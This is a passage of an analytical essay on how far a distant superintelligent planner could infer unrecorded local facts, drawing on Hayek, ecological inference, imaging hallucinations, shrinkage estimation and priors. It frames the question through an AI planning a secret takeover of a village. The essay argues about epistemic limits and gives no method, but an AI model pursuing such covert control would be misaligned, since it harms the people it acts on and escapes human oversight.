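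A model cannot remember a fact of this kind if it is missing from the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast spelling, which has patterns that a model can learn, with birthdays, which have none. When they asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a newly trained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument does not depend on how the model works inside. A model can avoid such errors by saying that it does not know, but it still cannot supply the date.

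### The sceptic's argument

The case against planning from a distance comes down to four premises:

1. A planner needs particular facts about the place its plan concerns.
2. Many of those facts are unrecorded.
3. Nobody can infer an unrecorded fact.
4. Intelligence creates no evidence.

If all four are true, a distant planner will lack facts that it needs, however intelligent it is.

How far the first premise holds depends on the plan. Hayek was concerned with making the best use of everything in an economy, which requires an enormous number of facts. Drago and Laine rely on his argument, but add in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments hold territory they badly mismanage. A rough goal needs fewer facts than an ideal one, but a plan that has to stay secret can still fail because of a single missing fact, such as which clerk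 would call the police.

The second premise is true of nearly every place today. Drago and Laine think a central planner would have to film every street, listen in on everyone and plant informers in cafés, and might even need probes in people's brains. The premise depends on how much people currently record, so it could stop being true.

The third premise is false as it stands. Suppose nobody has ever listed who has grain, but the planner has a miller's ledger from the spring. It includes 80% of the households with a store, which had grain milled, and 10% of the others, which were milling grain they had just bought. On the hill, it lists 64 of the 80 households with a store and 12 of the 120 without. The planner can name these 76 households as having grain and be right about 64 of them, or 84%. The miller recorded only customers, but whether a household had a store of grain affected whether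 it came to the mill.

If a fact follows no known pattern and isn't correlated with anything in the available data, nobody can do better than guess it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of people's birthdays that are missing from the data.

The fourth premise is true of thinking, because of the data-processing inequality. But thinking can reveal evidence in the documents that nobody had noticed, such as the connection between the ledger and the grain. A planner that can act can also get new evidence, for instance by telephoning the miller, so the premise limits it much less than one that has only the documents.

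### Patterns, traces and neither

Once the third premise is corrected, the argument applies only to some local facts. How much the planner can find out depends on which kind of fact it needs.

A superintelligence can predict some local facts from general patterns. For example, it can predict that somebody in the village settles quarrels, because nearly every village has such a person, and that stores of grain run low just before the harvest. These predictions are most reliable where the village is typical. If the official headman settles disputes in nine villages out of ten, the headman is the best guess, but that guess is wrong in this village, where people go to the schoolteacher. A pattern can also be useful when it leaves individual cases uncertain. If each hill household has a 40% chance of having grain, the best guess about any one household is that it has none. But someone looking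 for grain would still do far better to ask on the hill than in the valley, where households are much less likely to have any.

Other facts leave traces. A fallen bridge delays lorries, and a person with stored grain goes to the mill. A trace helps a planner only if it affects something the planner can examine. When a farmer buries a jar of seed, a neighbour who walks past can see the disturbed earth, though grass may have covered it by summer. A planner with a census table cannot see it at all. Still, people and machines have had some striking successes at identifying a person or a place from small traces.

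Some facts leave no trace in the planner's documents. A schoolteacher may privately blame one of two brothers for a feud, or a widow may have promised her neighbour a spare sack last night. The planner can list the possibilities and assign each a probability, but its documents would be the same if the schoolteacher blamed the other brother.

New records or better general knowledge can bring a local fact within reach. A camera on the riverbank, for example, would record the state of the bridge. Intelligence makes a real difference to general knowledge. Tree rings had always held traces of past rainfall, but nobody could read them until somebody worked out how rain affects the width of the rings. A superintelligence would probably find many more such traces in existing records. Nobody knows how many local facts would remain out of its reach, or how many of those a plan would need.

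### What AI adds to Hayek's problem

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, describes three ways AI makes local knowledge available to a central office. Software can read archives and working records that were too laborious to search. Other systems learn tacit skills from recordings of people at work, such as transcripts or driving data. AI also finds patterns that no person could list, as in fraud detection. The first two mostly bring more knowledge to the centre, while the third is the kind of inference this report is about. But fraud detection works from detailed records of individual payments, not from sparse data.

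Their main example is a direct answer to Hayek. A shopkeeper once knew more than any distant executive about surplus stock, half-empty lorries or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's headquarters can now reverse that advantage by analysing detailed data from the tills. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies already used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. These are good examples of central control over local decisions, but both companies had equipment in their shops that kept sending in data, and the planner has no such equipment in the village.

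In the essay's economic model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI has made local knowledge transferable, then work out who should own a firm's assets. They concede that AI does less well with rare situations and unusual tastes, but expect this gap to narrow as systems gather more data and get better at learning from a few examples.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that more data would not be enough. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and changes since earlier meetings, and she could not list all the cues. A file on the meeting might include a transcript and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake and some of the pauses, because somebody had decided in advance what was worth recording.

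This account explains well how local facts get lost on the way into a record, but it does not show that they cannot be recovered. A transcript that omits the speaker's pauses may keep the hesitant wording that went with them, and the firm's accounts may reveal the same trouble as the owner's posture. The Cosmos Institute accepts that self-driving cars have learned a skill long regarded as tacit. It argues that reading people is different in kind, because the manager belongs to the community and would suffer if she got it wrong. This may explain why she pays close attention, but a system without those ties and risks might still notice what she does.

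The institute's stronger point, which Tom Reed also makes, is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. He had some evidence for his guess, because he had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. A superintelligence with the same evidence might have made the same guess, but it would have had to sell the product to be sure.

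Another of the institute's examples seems to support the opposing view. In a story by the economist Israel Kirzner, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. The institute concludes that having information is different from being alert enough to act on it. That is true, but the mother already had everything she needed in her kitchen, and a more intelligent mind might well be more alert.

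In its July 2026 statement, Thinking Machines makes the same contrast with chess as the journalist Timothy B. Lee, and adds mathematics as another field that contains no hidden knowledge. It writes, "Outside the board, intelligence alone is not enough." The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells tools that organisations can use to train models on their own knowledge. The contrast is still fair, but it leaves out facts that are partly hidden, like the grain that shows up in a miller's ledger. The statement also claims that chefs and shopkeepers keep producing new knowledge as they work, which is harder to answer with better inference. They change a recipe or rearrange the shelves and see what happens, so even a complete record of a shop would soon be out of date.

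## When different local conditions leave the same data

A distant planner's documents would be the same whichever of two brothers the village schoolteacher privately blamed for a feud. A fact is underdetermined when two or more answers fit all the available data equally well, as both answers do here. Bayes' rule gives "equally well" an exact meaning. For two possible answers A and B, and data D, the odds after seeing the data are

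P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the data are equally likely under both answers, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay at their prior value. For example, if haulage notices are just as common whether people trust the headman or the schoolteacher, no number of notices will help show which of the two people trust.

More readings of the same kind can reduce random error, but they can't always show which conditions produced the data. Suppose a clerk weighs a loaded cart to find out how much grain is in it, and each reading is off by about 10 kg at random. The average of 100 readings is off by only about 1 kg, so repeated weighing gives an accurate total weight. But a 300 kg cart with 700 kg of grain weighs the same as a 400 kg cart with 600 kg of grain, and no number of readings can distinguish them. Statisticians say that the weight of the grain is not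 identifiable from such readings, because different grain weights can give every possible set of readings the same probability.

In practical cases the likelihoods differ, but the reasoner has too little data to tell the conditions apart. A planner with one month of reports can hardly tell whether boats cross the river on 50% or 55% of days, though three years of independent reports would settle it. Whether an apple is falling under gravity or in an accelerating rocket is also a practical case, since a sharp enough camera could distinguish the two.

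Even strict underdetermination is relative to a kind of data, so another kind may break the tie. The clerk, for example, could weigh the cart empty. Philosophers have also worried about ties that no observation could break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Descartes' evil demon, who could cause all our experiences to be as they are without any world of rocks and trees. Observation could reveal the village's secrets, since a guest in the schoolteacher's kitchen might hear the answer over dinner.

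### Working out individuals from totals

Official statistics contain many strict ties because they are mostly totals. In a second village, also of 1,000 households, a perfect census has counted 600 households that farm and 500 that hold a grain reserve. The planner wants to know what share of the farming households have a reserve.

| | Reserve | No reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | ? | ? | 600 |
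| Do not farm | ? | ? | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 400 households that do not farm can hold at most 400 of the 500 reserves, so farmers must hold at least 100. They may hold all 500. The share therefore lies anywhere between 100/600 and 500/600, or 17% and 83%. If x is the share of households that farm and t the share with a reserve, the general rule for the share p of farming households with a reserve is

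max(0, (t − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ p ≤ min(1, t / x)

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published bounds of this kind in 1953, and *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) notes that these bounds need no assumptions.

At the low end of the range, 17%, every household that does not farm has grain and most farmers have none, while at the high end, 83%, only farmers have any. The census is already exact, so repeating it would not narrow the range. If 950 of the households farmed, the census would narrow the share of farmers with a reserve to between 47% and 53%, but the share among the other 50 households could still be anything from none to all.

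Social scientists call this the ecological inference problem. *A Unified Theory of Scale* reports that in the 1930 US census, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.946 across nine large regions but only 0.203 across individuals. The sociologist William Robinson pointed this out in 1950, and the mistake of treating a correlation across regions as a correlation across individuals became known as the ecological fallacy.

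*A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Gary King, 1997) describes a case that reached a federal court in Ohio. The judges needed to know whether Black and white residents voted differently. In one district, 55,054 of the 80,760 people of voting age were Black, and the Democratic candidate had received 19,896 votes. On these figures, Black residents could have cast any number of those votes, from none to all 19,896. An expert witness using the standard method of the time nevertheless reported that 109.63% of Black voters had backed the Democrat.

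The method behind that figure uses totals from many small areas. Finer totals can narrow the range of possible answers, sometimes a good deal. Suppose the planner's second village consists of two hamlets of 500 households each. In the upper hamlet, 80% of households farm and 60% have a reserve. In the lower hamlet, both figures are 40%. Applying the bounds to each hamlet and adding up the results raises the bottom of the range from 17% to 33% and leaves the top at 83%.

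To get a single number, the analyst draws a line through the two hamlets and extends it. Reserves rise by half a point for every point of farming, so 70% of households would have reserves in a hamlet where everybody farmed, and 20% in one where nobody did. This assumes that farmers are equally likely to have reserves in both hamlets, and that non-farmers are too. But perhaps the upper hamlet has drier barns, and farming makes no difference within either hamlet. The share of farmers with reserves would then be 60% in one and 40% in the other, or 53% overall. Both accounts match every total exactly. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) describes the assumption that farming makes no difference within a hamlet as no weaker than the first assumption, and proposes relying only on the likely direction of such associations. If the planner assumes only that farmers in each hamlet are at least as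 likely as non-farmers there to have reserves, the range for farmers overall is 53% to 83%.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show how badly the line can mislead. George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 as a segregationist, got fewer votes in South Carolina counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina he got more votes in such counties, and someone who extended that line would conclude that Black voters there preferred him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of the Black respondents who had voted said they had voted for Wallace. White voters in North Carolina backed him more heavily where more of their neighbours were Black, and the county totals combine the two groups.

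King's own method keeps every estimate inside the bounds and adds statistical assumptions to choose a point within them. He concedes in his preface that no method will be precisely accurate in every instance, because the information about individuals is missing. More than twenty sets of authors have since proposed methods or adjustments. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested a range of methods on election data for which they knew the true answers. All of the methods tended to overstate how differently racial groups voted and understate how many people split their votes between parties. A superintelligence would probably know much better than these analysts when an assumption was likely to fail, but it would have learned that from other places and other records, because the totals are the same whether or not the assumption holds.

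### Reporting a range

A reasoner in this position can report the range of possible values. Economists call this partial identification, and *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* defines its central concept, the identified set, as the values that remain possible given the data and the assumptions. ("Identification" here means determining a quantity, not picking a person out of a list.) For the second village, the identified set is 17% to 83% with no assumptions, and it shrinks to a single value if the planner accepts either account of the hamlets.

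The economist Charles Manski did much to develop the approach. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, he restates the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. An analyst who wants a narrower answer than the data allow must add assumptions that other people may have no reason to accept. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski argues that philosophers' debates about underdetermination matter a great deal in practice, because underdetermination affects predictions that governments rely on.

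A modest assumption can narrow the range of possible answers while rarely excluding the true one. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows a group's behaviour to vary with the makeup of its neighbourhood, but only linearly, and tests the resulting bounds on 8,430 datasets where the truth was known. For the 88% of real datasets that met the paper's rule for using the method, the bounds were on average 44% narrower than Duncan and Davis's and still contained the true value about 99% of the time.

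Sometimes even a range as wide as 17% to 83% is enough to make a decision. If the planner means to send food unless at least 90% of farming households have a reserve, it should send the food, because every value in the range is below 90%. If the threshold is 50%, the totals don't settle the decision, and a planner that acts on a best guess of 50-odd per cent has only about an even chance of being right.

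### Patterns an instrument cannot register

The same difficulty appears in medical scanning, where a computer has to build a picture from indirect measurements. King points out that ecological inference is mathematically equivalent to parts of this problem. For example, a scanner might record only the total brightness of each row and each column in a two-by-two grid of squares.

| | First picture | Second picture |
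|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom row | 2, 4 | 1, 5 |

Both pictures have row sums of 4 and 6 and column sums of 5 and 5. The second is the first with a pattern added, +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row, and the scanner cannot register this pattern because it cancels out in every sum. Mathematicians call the collection of all such invisible patterns the kernel. If A stands for the measurement, x for the picture and z for a pattern in the kernel, then

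A(x + z) = A(x) + A(z) = A(x)

Adding any amount of z to the picture leaves the measurements unchanged. The household example works the same way. Moving a reserve from a household that does not farm to one that does changes four entries in the village's table by one each, but all the totals stay the same.

Machine-learning systems have become very good at producing sharp pictures from incomplete scans, but the kernel still limits them, as Gottschling and colleagues explain in *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025). If a system has learned to return the second picture perfectly from its row and column sums, it will also return the second picture when given the first picture's sums, because the sums are the same. It will then report a pattern that is not there. Researchers call such false but realistic details hallucinations. A system could instead return the average of the two pictures, but it would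 then be wrong by half the pattern every time, and no system can do better on both pictures.

A pattern that the instrument barely detects causes a different problem. Suppose a spot of brightness 10 changes the measurements by only 0.01. A system that gets the picture right both with and without the spot has to turn a change of 0.01 in the measurements into a change of 10 in the picture, so random noise of about 0.01 can make spots appear and vanish. Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method that performs too well on two or more images may hallucinate or become unstable in this way. They also show that such failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

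In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) test for this by estimating how much the realistic pictures that could have produced the same measurements can differ. This estimate indicates how large a false detail may be unavoidable, whatever the method. Knowing what sort of picture to expect rules out some of the possibilities, but those left may still differ in a detail that matters to a doctor.

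Iagaru and colleagues reproduce brain scans from a clinical study of software that speeds up MRI. The study rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated scans, yet found new artefacts in 84.8% of them. In two patients, the accelerated images contained marks that could have been mistaken for signs of disease. Other scans of the same patients confirmed there were no lesions in those places.

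A planner that wrote a full description of a village from a census table and a road map would run the same risk. It could invent feuds, debts and grain stores that were consistent with the documents and typical of the region. Greater intelligence would make these details more believable and so harder to catch, but it would make them more accurate only where the documents or general patterns constrained them. A superintelligence could avoid fooling itself by keeping track of which details it had guessed, but its plan would still depend on those guesses.

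### Traces that last and traces that vanish

How often do different local conditions leave the same data? Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this question, because geologists and palaeontologists also have to infer particular facts from whatever evidence survives.

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, is optimistic. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland holds that most past events leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters across the room, and surprisingly few fragments are enough to show what happened. This also explains why the perfect crime is so difficult. Removing one trace leaves the others in place, so a criminal has to remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust one by one.

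Historical scientists therefore look for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace that clearly favours one of the competing explanations. Before 1980 they had many explanations for the death of the dinosaurs, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about thirty times the normal concentration of the metal iridium in rock from that period, which left volcanoes and an asteroid as the plausible sources. Grains of shocked quartz in the same layer decided the matter for most geologists, because volcanoes do not produce quartz of that kind. Cleland argues that even without the iridium they would have had excellent grounds for believing in the impact, given the quartz, tiny glass droplets, soot and other traces. (It took further work on fossils to persuade palaeontologists that the impact had caused the extinction.)

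Turner, in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), replies that Cleland's conclusion does not follow. Scientists may be unable to choose between rival accounts of an event even when it has left many traces. A thousand footprints, for example, can show that an animal walked along a beach but not what colour it was. Natural processes keep destroying evidence, and they may destroy the traces that would have decided between the rival accounts.

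Cleland grants some of this. Traces fade and may disappear, and not every true account of the past has a smoking gun. When Cleland wrote, chemists and geologists had studied a Martian meteorite for years with the best available instruments and still disagreed about whether it contained fossil microbes. Pessimists have also been wrong about which facts are lost for good. Dinosaur colour was a favourite example, but a few years later palaeontologists found the remains of pigment structures in fossil feathers.

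Both views apply to the village. If a flood carries off the bridge, it leaves broken timbers downstream, fresh ruts on the road to the next crossing, late lorries and empty market stalls. Cleland's point is that any few of these traces would be enough to work out what happened. But suppose the villagers took the bridge down a day before the flood to save the timber. The water would wash away the sawdust and scour the posts, and the river bank would look much the same in either case. The difference matters to a planner that hopes to rebuild the bridge with the villagers' help. Turner would expect cases like this to be common, while Cleland would tell the investigator to look for other traces, such as sawn planks stored in a barn.

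Lewis claims only that the traces exist. As Cleland says, they may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for humans to decode, and here a superintelligence would have an advantage. It might work out the fate of the bridge from a pattern in market prices that no human analyst would notice. But the planks in the barn are no use to a distant planner. Most traces of the village's events are in mud, furniture and people's memories, and very little of that evidence reaches an office.

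Records also have a history separate from that of the things they describe. Currie (2021), in *Stepping forwards by looking back*, discusses the distinction between the time of the phenomena and the time of the data. Someone may have carefully counted the village's barns ten years ago and thrown the count away last spring. The planner has then lost that evidence, even if the barns haven't changed.

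### Asking a different question

The best reply to the sceptic is that a different kind of observation can immediately distinguish between conditions that left the same data. Shocked quartz did this for the asteroid, and the additional scans did it for the two patients. For the scanner with four squares, one diagonal sum is enough, because the squares from top left to bottom right add up to 7 in the first picture and 9 in the second.

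A planner that can make only a few enquiries needs a way to choose among them. The standard measure is expected information gain, the number of bits by which a question's answer should reduce, on average, the uncertainty about the fact X that the planner cares about. If a question q has possible answers a, then

EIG(q) = H(X) − Σ P(a | q) H(X | a, q)

This is the mutual information between the fact and the answer, which the planner works out for each question before asking any of them.

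In the second village, the number of farming households with a reserve could be anywhere from 100 to 500. If the planner considers all 401 possibilities equally likely, its uncertainty is 8.65 bits. The table assumes that every answer is truthful.

| Question | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|
| How many households farm, and how many have a reserve? | 0 |
| Does any household that does not farm have a reserve? | 0.03 |
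| Does this farming household, picked at random, have a reserve? | 0.11 |
| Do at least 300 of the farming households have a reserve? | 1.00 |
| How many of the farming households have a reserve? | 8.65 |

Answering the last question narrows the 17–83% range to a single figure, because the totals left only one number in the village's table undetermined. If 320 farming households have a reserve, the share is 53%, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction: 280 farming households without a reserve, 180 other households with one, and 220 without.

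The second question shows why the gain is an expected value. A "no" would also narrow the range to a single value, since all 500 reserves would then belong to farmers, but the planner's assumptions give this answer only one chance in 401. If the planner had reason to think there was a 50% chance that only farmers store grain, the same question would have an expected gain of one full bit. Background knowledge and intelligence help a great deal, because a reasoner with good hunches can ask questions that test them.

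Somebody has to know the answer and be willing to give it. If nobody has ever counted, the planner could ask 100 farming households chosen at random, which would normally put the share within nine points of the truth. Refusals are harder to deal with, since families with grain may prefer not to mention it. Suppose the planner reaches all 600 farming households, and 240 report a reserve, 240 report none and 120 refuse to answer. The share then lies between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of those 120 have one, which is still a much narrower range than 17% to 83%.

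It also matters whether the planner can choose its next question after getting the last answer. Cleland describes how the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for life in 1976, using experiments that scientists had fixed before launch. Soil given a radioactive nutrient released radioactive gas, as living soil on Earth would. Heating the soil beforehand prevented the reaction, which also suggested life. But a second dose of nutrient produced no new burst of gas, and some of the gas already released began to disappear. Nobody had expected this or could send the landers a new experiment to find out why. When Cleland wrote about 25 years later, two of the original investigators still maintained that they had found life, but most other scientists disagreed.

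A planner that has only a census table, a road map and a few notices is in the same position as the Viking scientists. More intelligence will not help it tell apart local conditions that would have produced the same documents. A planner with a telephone is much better off, even if it never sends anyone to the village, because it can ask the miller about grain and a haulier about the bridge, and use each answer to choose the next call. It is then limited by whether the people it calls know the answer and are willing to give it. If the plan is secret, it also matters whether any of them wonders why a stranger is asking.

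## Prior beliefs as a substitute for data

A planner that cannot telephone anyone has to rely on what it believed before it read its documents. The haulage notice, for example, is four times as likely to appear if the bridge is down as if it is standing. A planner with a 10% prior that the bridge is down ends at 31% after reading the notice. One that starts at 1% ends at 4%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 80%. All three reasoned correctly from the same notice, so they differ only because of their priors. Ten independent notices of this kind would make all three more than 99.9% sure that the bridge was down.

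When data are sparse, the answer depends mostly on the prior, which hardly matters when data are plentiful. How much a superintelligence could work out about a distant village therefore depends largely on how good its prior could be, meaning how much probability it would assign to what turns out to be true.

### Where priors come from

A reasoner that knows nothing about a subject can still prefer simple hypotheses. If nine wells along a road run dry in May, the simplest guess is that the tenth does too. Solomonoff induction turns this preference into a formula, but the formula suits laws better than local facts.

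Evolution gives animals priors they don't have to learn. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, long before it could have learned to balance by trial and error. But evolved priors suit the environment in which they evolved. People seem to learn to fear snakes more readily than to fear cars, though cars are the greater danger in most cities.

An AI gets most of its prior from training on records of other places. A model trained on ten thousand village surveys can make a fair estimate of how far people will walk for water in a village that wasn't among them, and which families there are likely to go without. Such records are the most promising source of priors for a superintelligence, which could learn from every digitised survey, census and court record. It could infer from them what a village has in common with others, but not how it differs.

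### A survey of 25 households

Statisticians have a standard method for combining records of many places with a little evidence about one. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published it in 1979 to estimate income per head in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. The US Census Bureau adopted it, according to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012). *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026) still treats it as the classical model for such problems.

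Suppose 20% of households across a region lack clean water, and village rates typically differ from that figure by 8 points. A surveyor visits 25 households in one village and finds that 11, or 44%, lack clean water. In a sample this small, chance alone produces a typical error of about 8 points.

The planner now has two figures for the village, 20% from the region and 44% from the survey. Let A be the square of the spread between villages and D the square of the sampling error. The survey then gets the weight

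w = A / (A + D) = 64 / (64 + 64) = 0.5

and the best estimate is

0.5 × 44% + 0.5 × 20% = 32%

with a typical error of √(AD / (A + D)) = √32, or about 5.7 points. Either figure alone would typically be off by 8. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the method pulls the survey result towards the regional rate. It works because villages at 44% are very rare in this region, whereas a surveyor in a village at 32% could easily happen to find 11 households without clean water instead of the expected 8.

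The 8-point sampling error depends partly on a prior belief, because it assumes the village has the regional rate. Calculating it from the 25 households alone gives 10 points, which lowers the estimate to 29%. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) notes that the model treats sampling errors as known, although in practice statisticians have to estimate them and usually smooth out the noise first.

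### What a prior is worth in households

In this example, the regional records provide exactly as much information as the survey of 25 households. More generally, a prior with a spread of s points provides as much information as a survey of about 1,600/s² households.

Fay and Herriot's method can replace the regional average with a prediction based on anything recorded about the village. Suppose the map shows that the village draws its water from an open river, and 36% of households in such villages lack clean water, with a spread of only 4 points. That prior carries as much weight as a survey of 100 households. The actual survey's weight drops to one fifth, and the estimate becomes 38%, give or take 3.6 points.

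A superintelligence could improve the prior a good deal. If it found patterns in the records that statisticians had missed, and so halved the spread again to 2 points, its prior would be as informative as a survey of 400 households. Any further improvement depends on how much of the variation between villages is related to something in the records. Two villages with identical records may differ by six points because a well-digger once married into one of them, and the planner could not tell from the records which village that was.

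### Better on average, worse for the unusual village

Shrinkage improves most estimates but makes a few worse. If the village's true rate is 44%, the survey alone was exactly right and the shrunken estimate of 32% is 12 points too low.

Suppose a village's true rate is d points away from the regional rate, and the surveyor repeats the survey many times. The shrunk estimate then has a typical error of

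√((d/2)² + 4²)

compared with 8 points for the survey alone. For a village at the regional rate, shrinkage halves the error to 4 points. For a village 24 points away, it raises the error to 12.6. The two methods do equally well at about 14 points, so if the villages' rates follow a bell curve, shrinkage helps about eleven villages in twelve and harms the twelfth.

The planner may care most about the twelfth village. If it sends a pump only to villages where more than 40% of households lack clean water, the twelfth will probably not get one, because the method gives it an 8% chance of being above that threshold.

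Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, point out that the usual version of the model cannot distinguish an unusual place from a badly measured one, so it shrinks both by the same amount. This happens because the model assumes that true rates follow a bell curve, on which only about one village in 740 would have a rate of 44% or more. They propose a horseshoe prior instead, under which most places are close to the prediction and a few are very far from it. With its scale set at 8 points, the horseshoe prior would turn a survey result of 28% into 23%, close to the bell curve's 24%. But it would turn 44% into 38%, so if the true rate were 44%, the error would be 6 points instead of 12.

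A third approach pulls each place's estimate towards those of its neighbours. When Bhadra and Polson compared methods on lip cancer rates in Scottish districts, this smoothing best predicted the districts left out of the data, because the disease varied gradually across the map. The horseshoe was better at picking out exceptional districts, which the smoothing hid. An analyst has to decide which kind of mistake matters more. Every approach also needs a survey, however small. Without one, the planner's estimate for the village is 20%, give or take 8, and no prior can show that the village is exceptional.

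### No best learner for every world

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem rules out a prior that works everywhere. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version, in which every possible world is equally likely. Observed data then provide no evidence about unseen cases, and no learning method does better than random guessing.

Suppose a hamlet has four households, and a surveyor finds that the first three lack clean water. Of the 16 possible combinations of households with and without clean water, two fit this finding, one where the fourth household has clean water and one where it doesn't. If all 16 were equally likely beforehand, the fourth household still has a 50% chance of lacking clean water. Under the same assumption, the last household in a village of 1,000 would also have a 50% chance, even if the other 999 all lacked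 clean water.

Treating all worlds as equally likely amounts to a firm belief that there are no patterns. It implies, before anyone has looked, that the share of the 1,000 households without clean water is almost certainly between 45% and 55%. By contrast, suppose a planner considered every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it found that the first three households lacked clean water, it would put the chance that the fourth did too at four in five. If it found the same in 999 households, it would be practically certain about the last.

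The usual reply is that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problems people want to solve share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. Structure would be extremely rare in a random draw. Fewer than one in 1,000 long strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, whereas census tables, maps and films compress easily. Lattimore and Hutter show that a preference for simple explanations is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorem when the truth is simple.

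This reply seems right, so the theorem is no argument against superintelligence in general. But the reply helps less with individual local facts. Once the planner has used every pattern it knows to predict which households have grain, what remains unknown is close to random, and even the most brilliant learner has hardly any advantage over a dull one in guessing it.

### Simple in which language?

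A preference for simplicity needs some way to measure it. The standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data in a fixed programming language. The choice of language affects the answer, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for all data x. Programs written in one language can run in the other with the help of an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so c need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters. It stays the same however much data there is. With plenty of data it hardly matters, but with little data it can decide the outcome.

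Suppose that in one language the hypothesis that the headman settles quarrels is 7 bits shorter than the hypothesis that the schoolteacher does, and in another it is 7 bits longer. Independent clues then arrive, each four times as likely if the schoolteacher settles quarrels, so each adds 2 bits of evidence for the schoolteacher. After three clues, a planner using the first language still favours the headman by two to one, while one using the second favours the schoolteacher by about 8,000 to one. After ten clues, both favour the schoolteacher by at least 8,000 to one.

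Real interpreters can be thousands of bits long, so in principle two languages could disagree by much more than this. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol means that the schoolteacher settles quarrels, but only a person who already suspected that answer would think of doing so. Most people would accept mathematics as a neutral vocabulary for the laws of physics, but there is no such vocabulary for village quarrels. An AI would probably describe them in terms it learned in training, so what looked simple to it would depend on the places it had read about.

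### A prior made from invented tables

TabPFN, a neural network that fills in missing entries in tables, is a direct test of what a learned prior can do with a small amount of data. Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). They generated each table from a randomly chosen web of causes and effects, adding noise and the kinds of irregularity that real tables have. By learning to predict missing entries in these tables, the network comes to approximate the predictions Bayes' rule would give, starting from a prior over every process that could have generated the tables.

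A user gives TabPFN a table in which only some rows have known answers. The network learns from those rows in context and predicts the rest. *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026) describes it as mainly suited to tables with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applies it to explosives and similar compounds, reports that it has outperformed the best earlier methods on a wide variety of tasks. It also takes a fraction of the time needed to tune XGBoost, a popular conventional method, and gives a probability for every possible answer. The report on a successor, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), lists many medical uses with few patients, such as predicting which people with Parkinson's disease will develop dementia.

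These results are good evidence that a prior can stand in for data. They are more striking because this prior contains no facts about any patient or place, only expectations about how the columns of a table tend to be related. Given a table of 200 surveyed villages, TabPFN could probably estimate the water supply in another village well from that village's other columns. But somebody would first have to survey the 200 villages and fill in the other columns for the new one, and the estimate could be wrong for a village that broke the pattern, as happens with Fay and Herriot's method.

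The quality of the predictions also depends on which artificial tables the developers choose. *Survival In-Context* (2026), which adapts the approach to predict how long patients survive, calls the prior "the central modeling assumption" because it defines the processes that the network can learn to infer. The paper introduces a new prior for survival data.

### Good predictions from a wrong law

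A prior that gives excellent answers to familiar questions may fail on a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in full the simulated-planet experiment that 张 describes. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. The model then predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

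They then asked it about the force on each planet. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the others badly. They trained it further on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. One of the five wrong formulas they got, each from a different sample of solar systems, was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

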